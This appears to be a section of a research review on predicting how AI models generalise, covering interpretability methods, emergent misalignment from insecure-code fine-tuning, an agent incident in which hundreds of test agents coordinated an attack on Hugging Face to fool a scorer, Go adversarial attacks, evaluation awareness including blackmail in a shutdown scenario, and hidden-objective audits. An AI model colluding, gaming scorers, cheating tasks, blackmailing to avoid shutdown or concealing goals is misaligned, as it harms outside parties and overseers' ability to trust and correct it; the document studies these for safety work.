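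A second experiment used 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can form the question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the training sentences fitted both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

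In 59 of the networks, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. Having such a head predicted which rule a network would use on unfamiliar sentences, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. The networks differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order, so their training settings couldn't have predicted this difference. But disabling these heads barely changed the networks' behaviour on familiar or unfamiliar sentences, which suggests that the heads indicate which rule a network uses without causing it to use that rule.

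These results are fairly strong for small networks, but a company with one large model would find them hard to use. Li and colleagues knew the two candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of networks to check that an attention pattern went with a rule. They call the mismatch between prediction and cause a proof of existence, and it took a different form in the English networks, where ablation had no effect rather than the opposite effect.

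### Predicting whether a language model's answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion weights. They tried to predict whether its answers would be right on five tasks:

- Indirect object identification asks the model to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the example of Mary and John.
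- PriceTag asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts.
- RAVEL asks for facts.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects that range from international law to abstract algebra.
- UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction.

Huang and colleagues made the prompts unfamiliar in two ways for each task, for example by writing prices in lira instead of dollars or by using names from another language. They chose changes that made the model less accurate without affecting how to work out the right answer. Rephrasing the sentences about names reduced its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

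Huang and colleagues' two methods start from algorithms that other researchers had proposed for these tasks. For the sentences about names, one step is to work out whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned. Huang and colleagues first found the activations that encode the result of this step on familiar prompts.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether those activations play the same role on an unfamiliar prompt. Suppose the prompt mentions Giulia and Marco, and the model answers "Marco", the second name. The researchers copy the activations for "first or second" from that run into a run on a familiar prompt about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". If the activations still encode the position of the answer, the output should change to "John", the second name there. The researchers repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more often the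 output changes as expected, the more confident they are that "Marco" was right.

Value probing takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the result of a step from the model's activations, such as whether a price is above the lower limit. If the classifier's confidence is low on an unfamiliar prompt, the method predicts that the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

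Huang and colleagues compared both methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The other was a probe that they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations chosen without knowing what they do, such as those at the end of the prompt. AUC-ROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Two of the ten changes show the pattern:

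| Method | Prices in dollars | Prices in lira | Familiar names | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best of these methods for prices in dollars, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation scored highest for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

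The gain was smaller where researchers knew less about how the model solves the task. On MMLU, where the questions share little except their format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81 and the model's confidence scored 0.77 when Huang and colleagues added distracting text. On longer UnlearnHP prompts, confidence scored higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's activations on the unfamiliar prompt, so it can't predict anything until somebody has run the model on that prompt. It then predicts only whether the answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be. This could help a company flag doubtful answers while people are using a model, but before release it would help only with prompts the company had already thought of. Li and colleagues, by contrast, could make their forecasts from attention heads before any unfamiliar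 string existed.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The heads in the English networks predicted the rule even though disabling them had no effect. This seems to contradict the claim, but predicting which of two rules a network follows is a different problem from predicting whether one answer is right. Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They think the model computes those steps easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

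### What a short description leaves out

Any stated algorithm omits some of what the program does, and a test on familiar inputs may not show whether the omission matters. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by comparing networks with simplified copies they had built. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. The original networks' predictions were perfect on familiar strings, almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

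Researchers can simplify a network by keeping only the strongest patterns in the numbers that determine its attention. A copy that kept four of these patterns gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar strings, but on new arrangements it was often wrong where the original was right. A researcher who relied on the copy would have underestimated what the network could do.

The copies seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and to lose finer detail. Suppose a copy kept only odd or even. After `[()`, it has to close the square bracket at depth 1, and it gets this right because no other bracket is at an odd depth. After `[({})`, it again has to close the square bracket, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is the curly one at depth 3, so it would wrongly choose a curly bracket. The copy would appear to work perfectly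 on strings with shallow nesting but fail on deeper ones.

Another simplification made the network attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified copy matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so this time a researcher relying on the copy would have overestimated the network. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks that predicted computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on other programming languages. When they simplified one attention head that helps to copy earlier words, predictions for repeated words matched the original 75% of the time on Java but as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. The gap did not appear on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a problem.

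A stated algorithm is usually much shorter than these simplified copies, so it leaves at least as much room for error. "This network follows the nesting rule" is a useful description of the 28 networks that rejected at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings, but it was exactly right for at most three of them. Running the program on a string always gives the network's actual answer. Someone with the stated algorithm can predict many answers without running anything, but has to trust that whatever the description leaves out won't affect them. Unless a proof covers the new inputs, that trust rests on induction. Even the certified circuit claims of He and colleagues apply only to the kind of prompt they sampled.

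Researchers may also find several explanations for one network. Méloux and colleagues report finding them at every stage of their experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match a network's internal steps, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activations.

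Having more than one explanation of a network is a problem when the explanations agree only on familiar inputs. It isn't a problem for the six-weight toy network, which can be described as "subtract, then drop the minus sign" or as "take the smaller number from the larger", because both descriptions are right for every pair of numbers. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic response, which is to require only that an explanation predicts behaviour or lets people change it. That makes it important to specify the inputs on which the explanation has to predict behaviour.

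Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a task with at least six solutions. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains every number exactly once. One solution is to sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10. Another is to look for duplicates, since ten numbers from that range with no duplicates must include all of them. In a smaller version with three numbers from 1 to 3, the two solutions always agree. If the list could also contain a 4, they would disagree about 3, 1, 4, which has no duplicates but isn't a rearrangement of 1, 2 and 3.

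Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its answers, producing many variants that should share its algorithm, and then compare activations. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other network about as much as it resembles its original. On this task, the test gave high scores to networks with the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 for pairs of different sorting methods and 0.01 for a sorting method paired with a counting method.

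They also applied the test to two families of language models that complete sentences about names. The scores were 0.73 and 0.92 for models in the same family and 0.13 for models in different families, which fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. Researchers might therefore be able to study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the test compares activations on a chosen set of sentences, so a match doesn't guarantee that the models will agree on other kinds of sentences.

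### Tests on practical tasks

A sparse autoencoder finds features, only a few of which are active at once. Many researchers hoped that each feature would represent a recognisable concept, making the concept easier to detect in new settings. In 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes to detect concepts under difficult conditions. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

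In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result. On unfamiliar inputs, sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes also took little compute, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders by pointing out that these tests involved concepts the researchers had already chosen. It argues that the method is more promising for finding concepts nobody had thought of. Finding such concepts could help testers choose unfamiliar inputs, as it might have with the watermark on the horse photographs. The negative results don't rule this out, but they suggest that someone who already knows what to look for may not need a sparse autoencoder.

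*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for interpretability. A competition proposed by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* would test whether contestants can detect such failures in models that do well at the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Contestants would get a problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change to the problem, and would have to predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. A model counts as not robust if it gets most of the altered versions wrong.

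For example, one problem gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides and asks for another length. The organisers have written its solution as a short program, so they can change the sides and calculate the new answer. They plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, and to keep 30 of the problems private for the final test.

The organisers tried two simple methods on one model with about eight billion weights. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points, so their ranking could change with more data.

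Contestants may use weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistics about a model's behaviour, so someone might win without explaining anything about the model's internals. The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough, but they call this an assumption and say that evidence against it would also be valuable. They scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

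## What behavioural testing of language models has found and missed

The experiments with brackets and prices tested behaviour that researchers had chosen in advance. Behavioural evaluation can also reveal behaviour nobody was looking for, because a tester can ask a language model about anything and read the reply. But systems with serious faults have passed such evaluations, and in several cases researchers have measured how much the evaluations missed.

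### Insecure code and its side effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a language model to write insecure code could change how it behaved on unrelated subjects. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with Python code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples were about harming people or about AI.

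After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time when asked for code, as expected. Betley and colleagues then asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its replies said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the team selected, 20% of the replies were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

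Models fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. It seems to matter that the replies in the first training set gave insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

In another version, the training replies were insecure only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase, but about 50% of the time on the eight questions when the phrase was included. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed this model.

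Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, while following up earlier work on whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is evidence that experts didn't foresee the effect, though the researchers were reacting to results they had been shown rather than making their own forecasts.

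The team knew exactly how the model was fine-tuned but never had GPT-4o's weights, because they trained it through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI had the weights but hadn't noticed the effect, so people who could only observe the model learned something that the owners of the complete program didn't know. Someone with the weights might still have been able to derive the effect, and later work suggests that part of its cause was discoverable.

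### Explaining it afterwards

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internal workings as well as their behaviour. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any, and in models that had never had safety training.

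They then used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. They tested 1,000 of these by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The one that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models give fewer.

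Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards anything that makes bad advice more likely. Making a malicious character more active does that, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely. This explanation fits the steering results well. It is less complete than the explanations of modular addition because it doesn't trace how the feature produces a particular answer. Wang and colleagues also say they have a limited understanding of how features are linked to behaviour.

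The feature also gave some warning of misalignment. It perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main set examined. When researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore indicated that more bad data would push the model towards misalignment. But the model trained on 5% bad data was not necessarily misaligned itself, so the warning might have been false for that model. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but it deceived users more often in other tests.

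Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared a model before and after a short round of training. When they looked for features without using the test prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had increased most. But they still had to measure misaligned behaviour to find out which of those features mattered.

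Later papers looked for signs of emergent misalignment in models before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and found that these could predict how aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant set of activation patterns before any misaligned version of the model existed, and supports the claim by intervening on those patterns and, for comparison, on random ones. If this holds up, someone with the weights could have found the cause before Betley and colleagues saw the effect, although they would have had little reason to look for it.

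*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35% across several models and subjects. In every model, fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened features for refusal. But among the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases, most had no obvious connection with alignment and responded to things like the structure of a conversation. A researcher who saw only a list of these features might not have picked out the few that mattered.

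### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Some behaviour has been observed only when many models were working on long tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated what happened with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began communicating and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was going on, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents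 hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood had access to about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the reasoning each agent wrote out before acting. They concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

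Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break into the target. They quickly found a way to produce the correct final answer without doing the task. But they expected the scorer to check their records and reject an answer obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, and the answers would have passed. Someone who knew only the real scoring rule might have predicted that the agents would hand in the answer and stop. The rule the agents mistakenly expected explains the attack, and investigators learned about that rule by reading what the agents wrote.

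The records also count against some more dramatic explanations. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. Agents gave other reasons for joining the attack, including finding the solution to a particular task and getting shared passwords or equipment. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

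These findings rest on what the agents wrote, and the reasons they gave may not be what caused them to act. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. That training might explain the behaviour better than any reason in the records, but it was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to establish how training and the conditions in which agents run give rise to such motives.

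The investigators also couldn't read all the records themselves, because many ran to millions of text fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so the account of motives may be too charitable. Just over 7% of the records contained faked commands, though those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The inquiry mostly covered the week of 7 to 13 July.

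Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and wrote about what had surprised her. But according to Greenblatt, OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Those earlier cases would have made it reasonable to expect more.

Deriving the attack from the weights would have been much harder, because each agent's input included messages from other agents, and its replies became input for others. Working out the result would have required simulating hundreds of agents together, along with the scorer, the software they used and the websites they reached. One broken task may have been enough to start the attack, since the first message on the main board was a request for help from an agent that couldn't solve its task.

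### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

Testers can also watch a system for years and miss a fault that appears often when someone uses the system in a certain way. The best measurements of this come from the board game Go. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Professionals and amateurs had trained with it since 2019, and it looked sound.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It learned from the results of repeated games against KataGo. It could see what move KataGo's network would make in any position but couldn't read the weights. The second program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. It won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten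 million positions.

The winning program loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by drawing it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

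Ordinary games hadn't revealed this fault because strong players rarely play in a way that produces such positions. A million more games of KataGo against itself might not have revealed it either. The people who found it relied entirely on KataGo's outputs, but they searched for inputs on which it would lose. Looking inside the network became useful later, once the team had a ring position. They changed one stone to break the ring and compared the activations. A few components at one layer responded very differently, but nobody would have known to make that comparison without the losing games.

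KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. A new version won all 50 test games against the original attacker while examining only 32 positions per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker for longer against versions like this one, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. The first was KataGo's own special training, which had continued until May 2024. A newly trained attacker beat that version in 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat nearly every attacker from earlier rounds, but a new attacker with less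 than 5% as much training won 81% of games against it when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, and also lost to ring attacks.

The new attacks were mostly small variations on the old one, with rings of a different size or different stones inside them. People who know the trick can defend against all of these about equally easily, but the networks' defence didn't carry over. In each case, a test with the old attacker would have suggested that the developers had fixed the fault. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining the two types of network greatly reduced an existing ring attacker's success rate, from an average of 70.44%. Results from the other defences suggest that an attacker trained specifically to beat the new network would be a more informative test.

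### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Sometimes the test inputs are typical but too few. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with hundreds of thousands of failures in 100 million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more about rare failures from the same 1,000 prompts.

Researchers start by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with the behaviour in question. A language model's replies vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal might get dangerous instructions one time in a million. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, researchers can calculate its probability without running the prompt repeatedly. A single forward pass gives the model's probability for each fragment of the sentence, and multiplying these together gives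 the probability of the whole sentence.

Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, but the largest one in a batch tends to rise as the batch grows. Statisticians have long studied the largest values in samples, for instance to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century from shorter records. Jones and colleagues use a result from that work. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. If n is large enough, then for many distributions

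−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of prompt. They estimate both constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then use the formula for larger values of n.

For example, suppose C is 64 and k is 0.301, which means that −ln Q(n) halves whenever n grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Probability for the worst prompt |
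|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | about 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | about 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | about 1 in 7 |

A company that tried 1,000 prompts once each would very probably see nothing wrong. But it could use the probability of the behaviour on each of those prompts to forecast that a set of 100,000 would include one that produces the behaviour about one time in seven.

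Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on models from Anthropic, mainly with prompts designed to get instructions for making dangerous substances. They also tested whether different background instructions led a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It was too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

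A forecast that may be ten times too high or too low is far more useful than a row of zeros. The company in the example would know that it has a problem, even if the true figure were 1 in 70.

Many uses of a model can also add up to a high risk even when each prompt is unlikely to produce the behaviour. If 10,000 people each send a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one person gets it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they used 1,000 prompts.

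Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and counted the replies that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts were still right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would elicit that information more than half the time. But this took at least a million replies, so the method lost much of its efficiency.

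All the forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model will change their approach until something works. KataGo's opponents did this, and no extrapolation from ordinary games would have predicted the ring attack. The method is also untested at the scale of a popular product. The largest groups of prompts in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to 100 million means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

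### One model with several scores

A model's test results also depend on how the test is set up. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The tests differed in the software that shows the model the game and manages the record of what has happened so far. The model scored 62.7% with the software that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI designed for handling long records.

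The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use for comparing models. A customer who uses OpenAI's features may be more interested in 99.9%. Both scores depend on the surrounding software as well as the trained network, so someone who had read only the weights could not predict either score without also knowing about that software.

How testers count results can matter even more. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

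The gap is so wide because METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the second figure to 75%, the S-shaped (logistic) curve that METR uses has to be extended to 256 hours before it crosses 50%. A change of 25 percentage points on the longest tasks has multiplied the horizon by 16, to a length much greater than that of any task in the test. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

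Neither way of counting is simply right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Someone who wants to use the model for work might reasonably count such runs as failures, but they would also want to know how often it cheats, which the horizon doesn't measure.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers have also tried to measure how common evaluation awareness is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model can tell tests from real use when asked and whether it considers this unprompted and acts on its conclusion. Most published figures measure the ability to tell them apart when asked.

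In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them to tell which came from tests and which from real use. The best model had an AUC-ROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. On transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, the best score was 0.95.

*EvalDetectBench* reports that these figures change with the wording of the question put to the model, and that wording that works for one model may not work for another. The figures also depend on which model wrote the transcript. A low score could therefore mean either that a model can't recognise tests or that the researchers worded the question badly.

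Other researchers have looked for the same information in the models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate test prompts from real ones in six models, and in every model the best probe had an AUC-ROC above 0.7. The activations therefore contain the information, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal strengthens with model size, in a regular pattern across several families. If the pattern continues, tests will become easier for models to recognise unless testers make them more realistic.

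*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier reports that Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, on being tested during an information-retrieval exercise, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often tell when its alignment was being tested and what the test was for.

Whether a model thinks it is being tested can have a large effect on results. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model working in a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If those rates stayed fixed, the overall blackmail rate would be about 11%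 in a version that the model recognised as a test nine times out of ten, and 55% in one that it never recognised.

That comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, because runs in which the model found the story convincing may have differed in other ways. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, published in September 2025, provides stronger evidence because the researchers altered the models' written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it didn't. The study mainly tested a kind of training meant to reduce such behaviour. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the training also made the model mention being tested more often. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use, and the researchers couldn't say how much.

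## Audits that combined internal access with behavioural tests

Testers examining an ordinary language model can't tell how many faults they missed, because nobody has a full list. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one group train a known property into a model and another group try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers can then compare what auditors learn from the model's internals with what they learn from its outputs.

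### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Reward models, the programs that grade a language model's replies during training, have flaws that the language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about such flaws, many of them invented, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim.

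Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. These three could examine its weights and activations and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data.

The result shows that fuller access helped, but not how much interpretability contributed. The training data contained documents describing the flaws, so a team could learn a lot by reading that data, without understanding any of the model's weights. Four teams are also too few to compare methods, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

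### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

To get around these limits, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit 56 models in *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Each behaviour had four versions. Half the models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. One method used good examples of concealment, and a stronger one also penalised confessions.

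The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every set of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

Three of the behavioural tools changed how the agent prompted the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continued plain text outside the chat format. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results.

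| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural, but they beat ordinary chat only when a helper did most of the work. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never used it.

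The five internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone. When models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the best tool of either kind, internal or behavioural, added only 2.1 points.

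Text completion may also have had an unfair advantage. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write more such documents when given plain text to continue. The method might work less well on a model that was not trained on descriptions of its fault.

Interpretability tools helped more in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by showing features related to regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each raised it to 15. But none of the internal tools helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. With user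 sampling and a helper, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had written messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried making the same claim.

The auditing agent often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

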